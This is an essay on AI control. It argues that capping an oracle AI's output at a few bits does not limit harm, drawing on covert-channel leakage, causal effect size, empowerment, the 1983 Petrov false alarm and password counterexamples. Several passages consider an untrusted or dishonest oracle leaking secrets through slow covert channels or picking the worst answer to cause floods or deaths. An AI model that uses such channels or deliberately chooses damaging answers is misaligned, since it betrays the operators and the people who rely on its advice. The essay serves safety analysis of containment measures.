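1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 ticks.

The capacity is the rate at which the channel can carry information in the long run, which here is the limit of n / (2^n − 1) as n grows, or zero. But the channel can still deliver any four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. If a tick is a millisecond, it can deliver a 20-bit message, enough to pick one project out of a million, in about 17 minutes. A 40-bit message would take about 35 years.

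A capacity of zero is therefore useful to know for someone worried about long files, but it doesn't rule out leaking a short secret. Another channel in the paper also has zero capacity, even though it carries 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise after that.

A bit limit on an oracle's whole output avoids this particular mistake, since it caps the length of the message and not the rate. But length doesn't measure how much damage a message can do either, and Moskowitz and Kang did not rely on it alone. They proposed a **small message criterion** with three parts: the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to send, and its fidelity, meaning how accurately it arrives. A designer who couldn't tolerate a ten-bit leak within a second might tolerate the same leak if it took a week, or if noise had garbled it badly enough. Moskowitz and Kang intended the criterion to supplement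 capacity, and they gave no general figures for what is tolerable but suggested that designers tighten it when the messages become more sensitive. This is sensible advice, but none of the three parts measures sensitivity, so somebody who knows what the messages are about has to judge it.

They also showed that adding noise to reduce capacity makes honest updates take more attempts. In one database, a Low user's update goes through only if every High user votes to accept it. A High user can leak a secret by rejecting to send a 1 and accepting to send a 0. Suppose 13 other users can also vote. If they always accept, the channel carries one bit per update. If each of them rejects 10% of updates at random, its capacity falls to about 0.15 bits, but when nobody is leaking and all 15 users reject at that rate, an update takes nearly five attempts on average. At a rejection rate of 35%, the capacity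 falls to about 0.002 bits, and an honest update takes about 640 attempts.

Their own solution, the "pump", slows the system less. It is a buffer that stores messages from Low programs, passes them on to High programs and confirms their receipt after a random delay. The delay depends on how fast the High programs have recently replied, so honest users wait little longer than they otherwise would, but it is hard for a High program to send even a short message quickly.

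### From secrecy to influence

The operators of an oracle want it to tell them things. They worry instead that it will get them to do something harmful. In computer security this is a question of integrity, which means protecting trusted decisions from untrusted sources.

Clarkson and Schneider defined **contamination** as the amount of untrusted information that reaches a trusted output, and showed that it is the mirror image of leakage, which runs from secret inputs to public outputs. They also defined **suppression**, the amount of information that an output loses, for example because an attacker has interfered with the program that computes it. Suppression has no counterpart in secrecy, and it matters for an oracle that lies. But an oracle can suppress at most one bit of the correct answer to a yes/no question, whether the question is about a chess opening or a failing dam.

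*Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (Newsome, McCamant and Song, 2009) counts the bits of control that an untrusted input has over a program. If an attacker can set a value in the program to any of N possibilities by choosing the input, the attacker has log₂ N **bits of influence** over that value. A customer who picks one of eight options from a menu has three bits of influence, and an attacker who can make a program on a 32-bit computer jump to any address has 32 bits of influence over what it does next.

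They used this count to improve software that detects attacks by tracking where untrusted data goes. Such software raises false alarms, because harmless requests also affect what a program does. When they applied the count to servers that the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms had attacked, it separated the real attacks from the false alarms.

This is good evidence that bits of influence can be useful, but how useful depends on the kind of attack. These attackers needed many bits because they had to send the program to an address they chose. An attacker who controls only whether a login program treats a user as a guest or as an administrator has one bit of influence, and can use it to do whatever an administrator can do.

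A bit limit restricts an oracle's influence by capping the number of different answers it can give. If the operators respond to each answer in a fixed way, a one-bit oracle can choose between at most two courses of action. This number does not depend on what the courses of action are or how much they differ.

Another weakness of mutual information as a measure of influence is that it has no direction. Smith notes that I(X;Y) always equals I(Y;X), so we can't tell from it whether X affects Y, Y affects X or something else affects both. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean similarly criticised an earlier security model for describing how information is shared rather than how it flows. He found it "very tricky" to treat causes properly in a model of flow. To establish that an oracle's answer made a difference, we need to know what would have happened if we had changed the answer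 and left everything else alone.

### Delay and meltdown

Suppose the engineers at a nuclear power station ask an oracle which of two valves to open, and it names each valve half the time. Opening the left valve keeps the plant running normally, and opening the right one causes a minor delay. The mutual information between the answer and the outcome is one bit, because anyone who knows the outcome can work out which valve the oracle named.

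If the two outcomes are swapped, opening the right valve causes a meltdown instead of a minor delay. Anyone who knows the outcome can still work out which valve the oracle named, so the mutual information is still one bit.

The same is true of any relabelling. Let Z be the outcome, and let f be a rule that gives each outcome a new name without giving two outcomes the same one. Each new name has the same probability as the old one, so the sum that defines entropy contains exactly the same terms, and

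H(f(Z)) = H(Z) and I(Y; f(Z)) = I(Y; Z).

Capacity doesn't change either, because it is the largest value mutual information can take. Min-entropy leakage also stays the same, because it depends on the largest probabilities, not on which outcomes have them.

Entropy doesn't measure how bad an outcome is, even when the outcome depends on chance. If opening the right valve has a 99% chance of causing a minor delay and a 1% chance of causing a meltdown, the outcome has an entropy of 0.08 bits. Swapping the two probabilities raises the chance of a meltdown to 99% but leaves the entropy at 0.08 bits.

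These measures can't limit consequences because they are calculated from probabilities alone, and we can make the consequences as much worse as we like without changing the probabilities. Any formula that uses only probabilities has the same problem, however sophisticated it is. Gain functions can also take consequences into account by assigning different gains to a meltdown and a delay, but the person who chooses the gain function has to supply that information.

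In Smith's election example, six people vote at random between two candidates. Publishing the tally raises an adversary's chance of guessing all six votes from 1/64 to 7/64, a min-entropy leakage of about 2.8 bits. Swapping the candidates' names on every ballot would leave the leakage unchanged, but the other candidate would take office unless the vote was tied.

In an essay published with Shannon's theory in *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), Warren Weaver divided the problem of communication into three levels. The technical problem is how accurately the symbols arrive. The semantic problem is how precisely they convey the intended meaning. The **effectiveness problem** is how well the received meaning affects conduct in the way the sender wanted. Shannon's theory addresses the technical problem. Weaver pointed out that a choice between two messages is worth one bit even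 if one is the whole text of the King James Bible and the other is "Yes".

Weaver nevertheless thought the technical theory had much to contribute to the other two levels, because a limit on how accurately symbols can arrive also limits how well a sender can use them to convey meaning or persuade. He was right, since a sender who can transmit only two messages can't reliably bring about a thousand different kinds of conduct. But this limits only how many kinds of conduct the sender can choose between, not what those kinds are.

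The decision theorist Ronald Howard was more critical in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He observed that if losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for dinner are equally probable, learning that either has happened conveys the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. He argued that a theory that uses only probabilities could never describe how important uncertainty is to a decision-maker. He proposed measuring the **value of information** instead, which is how much better the decision-maker can expect to do with the information than without it.

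In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its competitors' lowest bid. To put this in dollars, suppose its costs are equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from zero to $2 million. The company's best bid is $1.25 million. It wins 37.5% of the time and makes an average of $750,000 when it wins, for an expected profit of $281,250.

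If the company could learn its exact costs before bidding, its expected profit would rise by about $10,400. If it could learn the lowest rival bid instead, its expected profit would double, rising by $281,250, or 27 times as much. To the nearest $10,000, the costs have about 100 possible values and the rival bid about 200, so learning the costs takes roughly 6.6 bits and learning the bid takes roughly 7.6, only one bit more.

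These values assume that the information is true. If a rival convinced the company that the lowest competing bid would be $2 million, the company would bid just below that and almost certainly lose the contract. The false report would contain the same 7.6 bits as a true one but would cost the company nearly all of the $281,250 it could have expected to make with no information.

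## What causal effect size measures

The false report in Howard's example was expensive because the company would have bid lower without it. Every effect is this kind of comparison between what happens after one answer and what would have happened after another. The comparison is easy to get wrong because an oracle gives different answers in different circumstances, and those circumstances also affect what happens.

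### Setting the answer by hand

Suppose the grid manager now has many old transformers, half worn and half sound, and asks the oracle whether each will last the winter. The oracle correctly answers "no" for the worn ones and "yes" for the sound ones. As before, the manager replaces 90% of transformers after a "no" and leaves 98% in service after a "yes". A worn transformer left in service has a 50% chance of failing, while a sound or new one has a 1% chance.

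In the manager's records, 5.9% of transformers fail after a "no" and only 1% after a "yes". This difference doesn't show that "no" causes failures, because the oracle answers "no" only for transformers that were likely to fail anyway. To find the effect of the answer, we have to imagine forcing the same answer for every transformer, whatever its condition. If the answer is always "no", 3.45% fail. If it is always "yes", 25% fail, because nearly all the worn ones stay in service. Answering "no" instead of "yes" therefore lowers the failure rate by about 21.6 percentage points, even though the recorded failure rate is about six times as high after "no".

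Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines this forcing precisely. He describes a system by a set of equations, one for each variable, which specify how that variable responds to its causes. To **intervene** on a variable, we replace its equation with a constant and leave the other equations alone. He writes do(Y = y) for setting Y to y. P(Z | Y = y) is the probability of outcome Z in cases where the answer happened to be y, and P(Z | do(Y = y)) is its probability when somebody makes the answer y. A response function consists of the probabilities P(Z | do(Y = y)).

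If v(Z) is the value we place on outcome Z, the **average causal effect** of giving answer y instead of answer y₀ is

ACE(y, y₀) = E[v(Z) | do(Y = y)] − E[v(Z) | do(Y = y₀)].

The largest average effect that the choice of answer can have is the maximum of this difference over all pairs of permitted answers. With two answers there is only one pair, so the largest effect for the transformers is 21.6 points.

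Pearl argues that a record of past events can establish a causal effect only when combined with a causal assumption, such as the assumption here that the answer affects failures only through the manager's decision. A controlled experiment removes much of the need for such assumptions. The operators could have the program in front of the channel replace some answers at random and then compare the results, although some worn transformers would stay in service because of it. They would also learn only about the questions and readers in the experiment, so an average over routine questions about transformers would be a poor guide to the effect of the oracle answering a question about a reactor.

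### Outcome, scale and baseline

Whoever applies the formula has to choose which outcomes to look at, how to value them and what to use as y₀, and these choices can change how an answer is judged.

Suppose a hospital asks an oracle which of three drugs to give to 1,000 patients in an outbreak. With drug A, which the hospital normally uses, 900 would survive; with drug B, 940; and with drug C, 990. The oracle names B, and the hospital follows its advice.

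The answer saves 40 lives if the baseline is silence, after which the hospital would have used drug A. If the baseline is instead a trusted adviser who would have named drug C, the answer leads to 50 more deaths. A random choice among the three drugs would save about 943 people on average, so against that baseline the answer leads to about three more deaths.

All three comparisons are correct, but they suit different decisions. Silence is the natural baseline for deciding whether to consult the oracle. The trusted answer is better for detecting sabotage, because an oracle that knew about drug C and named B has let 50 people die. Medical statisticians often specify the baseline in the definition of the effect. *A Bayesian approach to Mendelian randomization with multiple pleiotropic variants*, for instance, defines the average causal effect relative to an explicit reference value.

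The baseline of silence can also change over time. If the hospital relies on the oracle for ten years and lays off its pharmacists, silence might leave only 600 survivors. The oracle could then name a drug that leaves 700 survivors and still appear to have saved 100 lives. Proposals to penalize an AI for its impact face the same choice of baseline.

The largest effect over all pairs of options doesn't need a baseline. Here it is 90 lives, the difference between drugs A and C, and it measures how much is at stake for the hospital when it lets an untrusted system choose. But the size of the effect depends on which outcome is measured. If drug A costs $10 per patient, drug B $11 and drug C $12, the choice changes total spending by at most $2,000.

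Which of two effects is larger can also depend on whether we measure them by difference or by ratio, both of which Pearl gives as common ways of comparing two interventions. An answer that raises someone's risk of death from one in a million to two in a million doubles it, while an answer that raises the risk from 40% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.5. Almost anybody would rather receive the first answer, even though it has the larger effect when measured by ratio.

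An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, a blog on causal inference, describes a drug trial in which 10% of patients die whether or not they receive the drug. The drug might do nothing, or it might save the 10% who would otherwise have died and kill a different 10%. Its average causal effect on deaths is zero in both cases, but in the second case it changes whether 20% of patients live or die.

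### The rare alarm

After choosing an outcome, a scale and a baseline, we can compare the size of an effect with the number of bits that caused it. Suppose a city of a million people has a siren that signals everyone to leave. It has a one-in-a-million chance of sounding on any given day. If it sounds, 900,000 people get into their cars; otherwise, everyone stays at home.

The siren's entropy is

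H = −0.000001 × log₂ 0.000001 − 0.999999 × log₂ 0.999999 ≈ 0.00002 bits per day.

At this rate the siren would take about 128 years to produce one bit. Since an output can't reveal more information than it contains, the siren can reveal at most 0.00002 bits each day about the traffic or anything else.

The average causal effect of sounding the siren, compared with leaving it silent, is 900,000 people on the roads. The one-in-a-million probability doesn't enter this calculation, because do(siren) sets the siren to sound however often it normally would. If the siren sounded a thousand times less often, its entropy would fall to about 0.00000003 bits per day, but sounding it would still send 900,000 people onto the roads.

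Suppose a machine in the same city prints 1,000 random bits every day, and a clerk files them unread. Its output has nearly 47 million times the siren's entropy. If we replace today's printout with any other, nobody does anything differently, so the printout's effect on the city is zero.

| | Small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Few bits** | A one-bit answer about which of two similar pens to buy | A siren with 0.00002 bits of entropy per day that empties a city |
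| **Many bits** | 1,000 random bits per day that nobody reads | A ten-million-bit design for a power station that engineers then build |

The siren's rarity matters if only random faults set it off. In that case it puts an average of 0.9 people per day on the roads, and the city should plan for that figure. But if an untrusted system controls the siren, the probability of one in a million describes how the system has behaved so far, and the system can change it tomorrow. The city's records would give little warning, since a siren this rare has a 99.6% chance of staying silent for ten years.

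*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) describes mutual information as measuring *factual* influence, and channel capacity as measuring *potential* influence, because capacity takes account of inputs that rarely or never occur. The siren has a capacity of one bit per day, however seldom it sounds. Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information, partly because it is hard to estimate the effects of rare inputs from sparse data. That makes sense for a scientist explaining what usually happens. Someone guarding against an untrusted system should prefer capacity, because the system may be saving a rare input for later. But capacity doesn't distinguish this siren from a bell that tells one family when dinner is ready, which also carries one bit.

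### Causal influence in bits

Several researchers have kept the bit as their unit and tried to make it track causes. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, began with a river. To find out where its water goes, we can add a dye that doesn't normally occur in the river and look for it downstream. With information, the equivalent is to set a variable at random, independently of everything else, and see how much of that random setting shows up elsewhere. They call the result **information flow**. From an answer Y to an outcome Z, it is

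I(Y → Z) = Σ_y p(y) Σ_z p(z | do(y)) log₂ [ p(z | do(y)) / Σ_y′ p(y′) p(z | do(y′)) ].

As *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out, this becomes ordinary mutual information if we replace the interventions with observations.

For the transformers, the mutual information between the oracle's answer and a failure is about 0.014 bits, while the information flow is about 0.076 bits, about five times as much. The records understate the oracle's influence because most of the failures it could have caused didn't happen.

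We can picture one of Ay and Polani's examples as two clerks who each write down the result of the same coin toss, and a lamp that lights up if their notes differ. The notes always agree, so they share one bit of mutual information. But changing one clerk's note would not change the other's, so no information flows between them. The coin and the lamp share no mutual information, because the lamp never lights. If we fix one clerk's note and toss the coin again, however, the coin determines whether the lamp lights, so one bit flows from the coin to the lamp.

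Interventions disturb the system, and *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) questions whether a measure based on them describes how information flows when nobody is intervening. This concern matters less for an oracle, because its operators want to know what would happen if the answer changed.

Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of a causal link by cutting it and replacing the values it carried with random ones that occur as often as the real ones did. The strength is the distance in bits (the relative entropy) between how the system behaved before the cut and how it behaves afterwards. In their example of a vaccine that works less well for older people, cutting the link means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or who wanted one. For an oracle, it means replacing the answers with random ones in the same proportions, so the measure's baseline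 is a random answer.

Janzing and colleagues' measure detects links that information flow can miss. Suppose a single clerk copies down the result of the coin flip, and a lamp lights up if the copy is wrong. The copy is always right, so the lamp stays dark. If we fix the coin, the clerk's note is fixed too, and no information flows from the note to the lamp. If we set the note without fixing the coin, the lamp lights half the time whatever we write, so the flow is again zero. But if we cut the link from the note to the lamp and feed the lamp random values instead, it lights half the time. Their measure therefore gives the link a strength of one bit, which seems right, since the lamp stays dark only because of the clerk's note.

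An oracle that answers many questions may also react to events between its answers. *Directed Information* (2026) splits the mutual information between two sequences into a part that runs from the first to the second and a part that runs back. Suppose rain falls on half of all days at random, and an oracle announces each morning whether it rained the day before. Its announcements share about one bit per day with the weather, and all of that information runs from the weather to the oracle.

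These measures improve on mutual information because they have a direction and can separate an answer's influence from that of a common cause. But like the leakage measures, they stay the same when the outcomes are renamed.

### Empowerment and the number of futures

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of how much control an agent has. An agent's **empowerment** is the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it later senses. If A is a sequence of actions and S is the state of the sensors afterwards, then

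empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

Empowerment was proposed as a general goal for animals and robots that have no specific task. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a later introduction to the idea, gives the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one even when they have no wine to open, because it gives them another option. Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so an agent that can sound a siren has the same empowerment whether or not it ever does.

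Empowerment also depends on which outcomes we count. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand has the same outcome as turning it with the right if we count only which page is visible afterwards, but a different one if we also count the sensation of the moving hand. They count only what the agent itself can sense. This is reasonable for a robot exploring its surroundings, but a poor choice for an oracle in a sealed box, which would have zero empowerment if it never found out what its answers did. To measure the oracle's influence, we have to look at the world outside the box. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of outcome explicit by adding a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. For example, the machine that prints random bits has 1,000 bits of influence per day if we count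 the state of the clerk's filing cabinet, but none if we count only the traffic.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a person's empowerment can differ greatly from their ability to get what they want. The paper compares empowerment with a measure based on the probability that a person would reach each of several possible goals by pursuing it. An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment may choose an interface with enormous control over things that don't matter to any of those goals. For instance, it might prefer 20 switches for decorative lights, which have 2^20 settings, to a single switch for the heating, even if the person is freezing. In simulations of small random environments, the paper's measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half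 the time. That rate may not carry over to real environments, which aren't random, but the argument about irrelevant switches doesn't depend on the simulations.

Empowerment describes exactly what a bit limit restricts. If everything in the world except the oracle's output is held fixed, each output leads to one future or, if chance plays a part, to one probability distribution over futures. A k-bit limit leaves at most 2^k outputs, so the oracle can choose between at most 2^k such futures or distributions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses events could take. A k-bit oracle therefore has at most k bits of empowerment, whatever we observe.

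This argument concerns only the number of futures, not how much they differ in value. If the oracle's readers bring about one future after a "yes" and another after a "no", and the values of those futures differ by D, the one-bit answer has an effect of size D, however large D is. The empowerment is one bit whether D is a dollar or a trillion dollars. An oracle that chooses among 1,024 shades of paint for a hospital corridor has ten times the empowerment of one that decides whether the hospital stays open.

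### The objection from chaos

One reason to doubt that effect size is a useful quantity is that weather is chaotic, so small disturbances grow. Saying "yes" moves the air a little differently from saying "no". If that difference doubles every day, it will be about a trillion times as large after 40 days, and before long the two answers will lead to different storms in different places. If every answer has vast effects, even an answer about a chess opening, then nothing could prevent them, and it seems pointless to complain that a bit limit allows them.

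An AI's output can determine whether an event happens without changing the event's probability. Suppose an oracle AI answers only "yes" or "no", and a city has a 10% chance of a hurricane next year whichever answer it gives. Suppose also that by then chaos has made the weather after "yes" independent of the weather after "no". There is a 9% chance that the hurricane comes only if the oracle says "yes", and a 9% chance that it comes only if the oracle says "no", so the choice of word has an 18% chance of deciding whether the city gets a hurricane. But the average causal effect is zero, because each word is as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one. An oracle trying to destroy the city would have no reason to prefer either answer.

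What matters is how much the author of an answer knows. Let U stand for everything besides the answer that affects the outcome, and let v(y, U) be the value of what happens after answer y. The total difference that the choice of answer makes is

T = E[ max_y v(y, U) − min_y v(y, U) ].

Now let K be what the author knows about U before answering. The difference that the author can foresee and steer is

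S = E[ max_y E(v | do(y), K) − min_y E(v | do(y), K) ].

S is the largest average effect over all pairs of answers if the author knows nothing, and it equals T if the author knows everything. Learning more can raise S but never lower it, because the author can ignore what it has learned.

The drug that saves 10% of patients and kills another 10% shows how far apart these extremes can be. Suppose an oracle recommends for or against the drug for each patient. If it can't tell the patients apart, 10% die whatever it recommends, so S is zero. If it can predict how each patient would respond, it can prevent every death by recommending the drug only to the patients the drug would save. It can also cause 20% to die by recommending the drug to exactly those it would kill and advising against it for those it would save. S is then 20 percentage points, but the oracle still sends one bit per patient,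 and a trial would still show no average effect.

One example from Janzing and colleagues amounts to a lock that opens only if an oracle's answer differs from the result of a hidden coin toss. Either answer opens the lock half the time, so an oracle that can't see the coin has no influence over the lock on average. If the oracle can see the coin, it can choose whether the lock opens, and its empowerment rises from zero bits to one. This illustrates Klyubin and colleagues' remark that knowing the state of the surroundings can increase an agent's empowerment.

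S is the difference that matters for safety against an untrusted oracle, because an oracle can use its answers to pursue a goal only to the extent that it can predict their effects. Accidents also matter, since a siren that sounds by mistake still empties the city, but the average causal effect already accounts for them. Neither measure includes a hurricane that nobody could have predicted from the answer.

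This reply depends on the oracle being unable to forecast the storms its words will cause, and chaos makes such forecasts hard. If errors double every day, each extra day of foresight requires one more bit of precision about every quantity the forecast depends on. To foresee the effect of a word 40 days later, the oracle would need to know the state of the air to about one part in a trillion. Intelligence alone can't supply measurements that nobody has taken, so even a very capable oracle probably couldn't steer the weather by choosing between "yes" and "no".

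Predicting that a city will empty when the siren sounds does not require such precision. Predicting the effects of most answers people ask for doesn't require it either, because they have usually decided in advance what they will do after each one. For example, an oracle that has read the hospital's question can predict that the patients will get whichever drug it names.

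## Why a single bit can have a large effect

If the people who read an oracle's answer have already decided what to do in each case, the answer only selects one of their plans. Selecting between two plans takes one bit, and the effect of that bit is the difference between the outcomes of the two plans.

### The argument

1. The effect of giving one output instead of another is the difference between what happens after the first and what happens after the second.
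2. The response function determines what happens after each output, so it determines the difference.
3. A bit limit caps the number of possible outputs and does nothing to the response function.
4. Therefore, for any limit of at least one bit and any size of effect M, some response function gives a permitted output an effect of M.

To prove the conclusion, take any two permitted outputs, y₀ and y₁. Suppose that people respond to y₀ in a way that leads to an outcome worth 0, and to y₁ in a way that leads to an outcome worth M. Then

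E[v(Z) | do(Y = y₁)] − E[v(Z) | do(Y = y₀)] = M − 0 = M.

The limit k does not appear in this calculation. It only has to be at least 1, because with zero bits there is one possible output and so no choice to make.

In practice M can't exceed the difference between the best and worst outcomes that anybody could bring about, but this limit is the same for a one-bit output as for a million-bit one.

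### Is this trivial?

One might object that the conclusion is too weak to matter, since it requires only that *some* response function give one bit a huge effect. We can also imagine a world in which sneezing sets off volcanoes, but that is no reason to ban sneezing. Perhaps short outputs nearly always have small effects in the actual world.

Speed limits show how this objection could succeed. A speed limit can't guarantee that a crash will be minor, since even a slow car could roll over a detonator. Speed limits are still useful because doubling a car's speed quadruples its kinetic energy, which makes almost any crash worse. If the effect of an answer grew similarly with its length, a bit limit would be a good safeguard despite the argument above.

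For any one question, removing possible answers can't increase the largest difference in outcome between those that remain, but it may not reduce it either. The hospital in the earlier example could expect 900 survivors with drug A, 940 with drug B and 990 with drug C. Removing either B or C reduces the information in the answer from 1.58 bits to one. Removing B leaves the largest difference at 90 survivors, while removing C reduces it to 40. The operators couldn't tell which removal made the choice safer without knowing what the drugs do.

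People consult a powerful and untrusted AI about a yes/no question when they expect the answer to be valuable, and a valuable answer has to have a large effect. So although the objection is right that most one-bit messages hardly matter, the answers people seek from such an AI are not a random sample of those messages.

We can make this precise with S, the difference that an oracle can foresee and steer when it knows K. Let V be the average gain from honest answers, compared with always acting on whichever single answer is best overall:

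V = E[ max_y E(v | do(y), K) ] − max_y E(v | do(y)).

S has the same first term as V, but subtracts the value of always getting the worst answer for the circumstances. That value can't be higher than the value of always acting on the same answer, so V never exceeds S. If honest answers would be worth $10 million to the operators, the oracle has at least $10 million of influence to misuse.

Suppose the government can repair only one of two dams, one of which is about to burst. Each is equally likely to be the one, and a flood would cost $100 million. Without advice, the government repairs the wrong dam half the time and loses $50 million on average. An honest oracle would save it that $50 million. A dishonest oracle with the same knowledge could make it lose $100 million every time, so S is $100 million. The operators could shrink S by asking about something less important, but then they would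 also gain less from an honest answer.

### Where large responses come from

Suppose an official asks an oracle whether the grain in a warehouse is fit to eat. If the answer is "no", a clerk sends a sample to a laboratory for a $200 test. A false "no" then wastes about $200 and causes a day's delay.

Suppose the official has left standing orders to burn any grain the oracle rejects. If the warehouse holds ten tonnes at $250 a tonne, a false "no" destroys $2,500 worth of grain. If it holds 100,000 tonnes, a false "no" destroys $25 million worth, and people may go hungry. If the official had instead asked whether the warehouse needed repainting, a false "no" would have done little harm.

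The oracle answers "no" in each of these examples, after other people have put the grain, the fuel or the orders in place. The intuition that small causes have small effects is unreliable here because an answer can trigger a plan without supplying the means to carry it out, just as a light switch can turn on a lamp without supplying the electricity.

The plan can also supply detail that the answer lacks. If engineers have a ten-million-bit design for a power station and are waiting for the oracle's permission to build it, a one-bit "yes" can lead to the whole station being built, even though that answer could not have specified a different design.

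### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system signalled that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation, concluded that the alarm was false, and reported this to the command centre above him. In the popular account, his report prevented a nuclear war.

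*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives three examples of the threat levels the warning system could indicate: a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch. Together with silence, these make four possible outputs, or two bits. Petrov's verdict on whether the alarm was real or false was one bit.

According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever survived. The project rejects the popular assumption that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles in response to a warning. At least three command centres stood above Petrov's, ending with the General Staff, and the project considers it certain that one of them would have recognized the alarm as false.

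Even if they had all believed it, the Soviet Union could not have launched its missiles straight away. According to Podvig, the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. The country's leaders would first have had to issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not authorize a launch. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. After that, the leaders could still have chosen not to respond.

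Others have argued that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had believed an attack was under way and had only minutes to decide. Podvig's detailed account of the procedures makes this seem less likely, but he warns that the historical record is fragmentary. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project also accepts that we don't know what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, and praises him for reporting it as false.

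Both sides agree that Petrov reported a false alarm, and they could agree on the number of bits in his report. They disagree about the response function, which here means what his superiors would have done after a different report. If the popular account is right, that one bit may have decided whether hundreds of millions of people lived. Its effect was probably much smaller if Podvig is right, because several groups would have checked the alarm before acting on it.

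The response can also change while the message stays the same. In 2020, Russia's published doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking it or its allies. Podvig notes that this may be meant to keep adversaries uncertain, and that the procedures may not have changed much since Soviet times. But if Russia did decide to launch on warning, the same two-bit alarm would become far more dangerous.

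### The password and the million-bit message

The comparison so far has been between bits and lives or dollars, which are different units. Someone might still hope that a limit holds when information and control are both measured in bits, so that learning a little about the world gives a person only a little more control over it.

A contributor to an AI alignment forum turned this hope into a conjecture that observing n more bits allows a system to steer the world by at most n more bits. To measure steering, we could give someone a random goal, written as a long string of ones and zeros, let them act, and see how much of the goal an onlooker could work out from the outcome. The number of bits of steering is the largest possible mutual information between goal and outcome.

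The conjecture fits the case of the lock that opens only if an answer differs from a hidden coin toss. Seeing the coin is one bit of observation, and it adds one bit of steering.

But the same contributor then found a counterexample. Imagine a channel that can carry a message of a million bits but is guarded by a random 50-bit password. The sender submits a message and a guess at the password together. If the guess is right, the message goes through. Otherwise, the channel delivers only zeros. A sender who doesn't know the password has one chance in 2^50 of guessing it, so the amount of steering is about

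2^−50 × 1,000,000 ≈ 0.000000001 bits.

A sender who knows the password can steer with all million bits of the message. Observing fifty bits therefore adds a million bits of steering, and a longer message would add more.

Even a one-bit password is enough to refute the conjecture. A sender who guesses the password gets the message through half the time and can steer by about 500,000 bits. Seeing the password first raises that to a million, so observing one bit adds about 500,000 bits of steering.

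An oracle's answer is an observation for the people who act on it. If the oracle reveals the 50-bit password to a reader, that reader gains control of the million-bit channel. The oracle still chooses between at most 2^50 distinguishable futures, but in one of them someone else has enormous control. Whether this is dangerous depends on who the reader is and what the channel connects to.

### A world built like a lock

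Another forum contributor found the counterexample unsatisfying and tried to disprove it. Physical laws at the smallest scale appear to be reversible, meaning they never destroy information, but the password channel erases whatever was at its far end. Perhaps a world with reversible laws would not allow such large gains.

The contributor modelled the world as one long string of bits and its laws as a series of reversible operations on them. In this world, nobody can copy a message over other data, because that would erase the data. But a law can *swap* two bits if certain other bits match, which is enough to make a lock. Somebody who knows how to set the key bits can, in principle, swap a message of any length into place.

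The contributor concluded that the counterexample still holds, with some conditions. One is that the sender must know the laws as well as the password. In a world of about a million bits (2^20), it takes 20 bits to specify the position of one bit. An operation that checks two bits and swaps two others therefore takes 80 bits to describe. Swapping a 1,000-bit message one bit at a time takes 1,000 such operations, or 80,000 bits of description, far more than the message contains. But if the positions follow a regular pattern, the sender can describe the whole procedure as a loop in only about 90 bits. A message ten times as long needs about four more bits.

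The sender may also not know some of the laws. Unknown operations gradually scramble the bits that the sender is relying on, and the number that remain reliable shrinks exponentially over time. Like the oracle that can't foresee storms, the sender gets the most use from a password whose effects are quick and predictable.

The last condition is that the world must already contain the lock. The contributor left open whether such locks would ever arise naturally. This hardly matters for oracles, because people build such locks all the time. A bank account releases its entire balance to anyone with the right password, and an official who orders rejected grain to be burned has built a lock that opens when the answer is "no".

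One commenter on this analysis thought that the counterexample overstates the password's contribution. Suppose a button opens a large number of doors at once. The doors can only be all open or all closed, so whoever controls the button selects one of two futures, which is one bit of steering, even though pressing it seems to determine the position of every door. Whoever installed the button had already ruled out every other combination. Similarly, a thief who learns a rich player's 40-bit login for an online game can do a lot with it, but only because the thief already knows how the game works.

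This seems right as an account of who deserves the credit, but it doesn't make the button any less dangerous. If the doors are the floodgates of a dam, the person who presses the button floods the valley, even though engineers did nearly all the work that made this possible. The effect of a press is the difference between what happens if the button is pressed and what happens if it isn't, however much work went into making either outcome possible.

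Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a forum post, reviews several ways to measure how strongly somebody has steered events. One of them, due to Yudkowsky, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that things would have turned out at least this well by default. Achieving something that had a one in four chance of happening anyway therefore counts as two bits.

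A commenter on that post imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world, and the other produces a taco. The measure gives the first press a vastly higher score, which the commenter considered a flaw because the score depends so heavily on the surroundings.

Suppose the best possible world had only one chance in 2^100 of coming about by itself. Pressing the first button then counts as 100 bits compared with a world that has no buttons, but as one bit compared with pressing one of the two buttons at random. The defenders of the password and their critic can both be right, if they are using different baselines. But neither number measures how much better the best possible world is than a taco, because the calculation uses only the order in which somebody ranks the outcomes.

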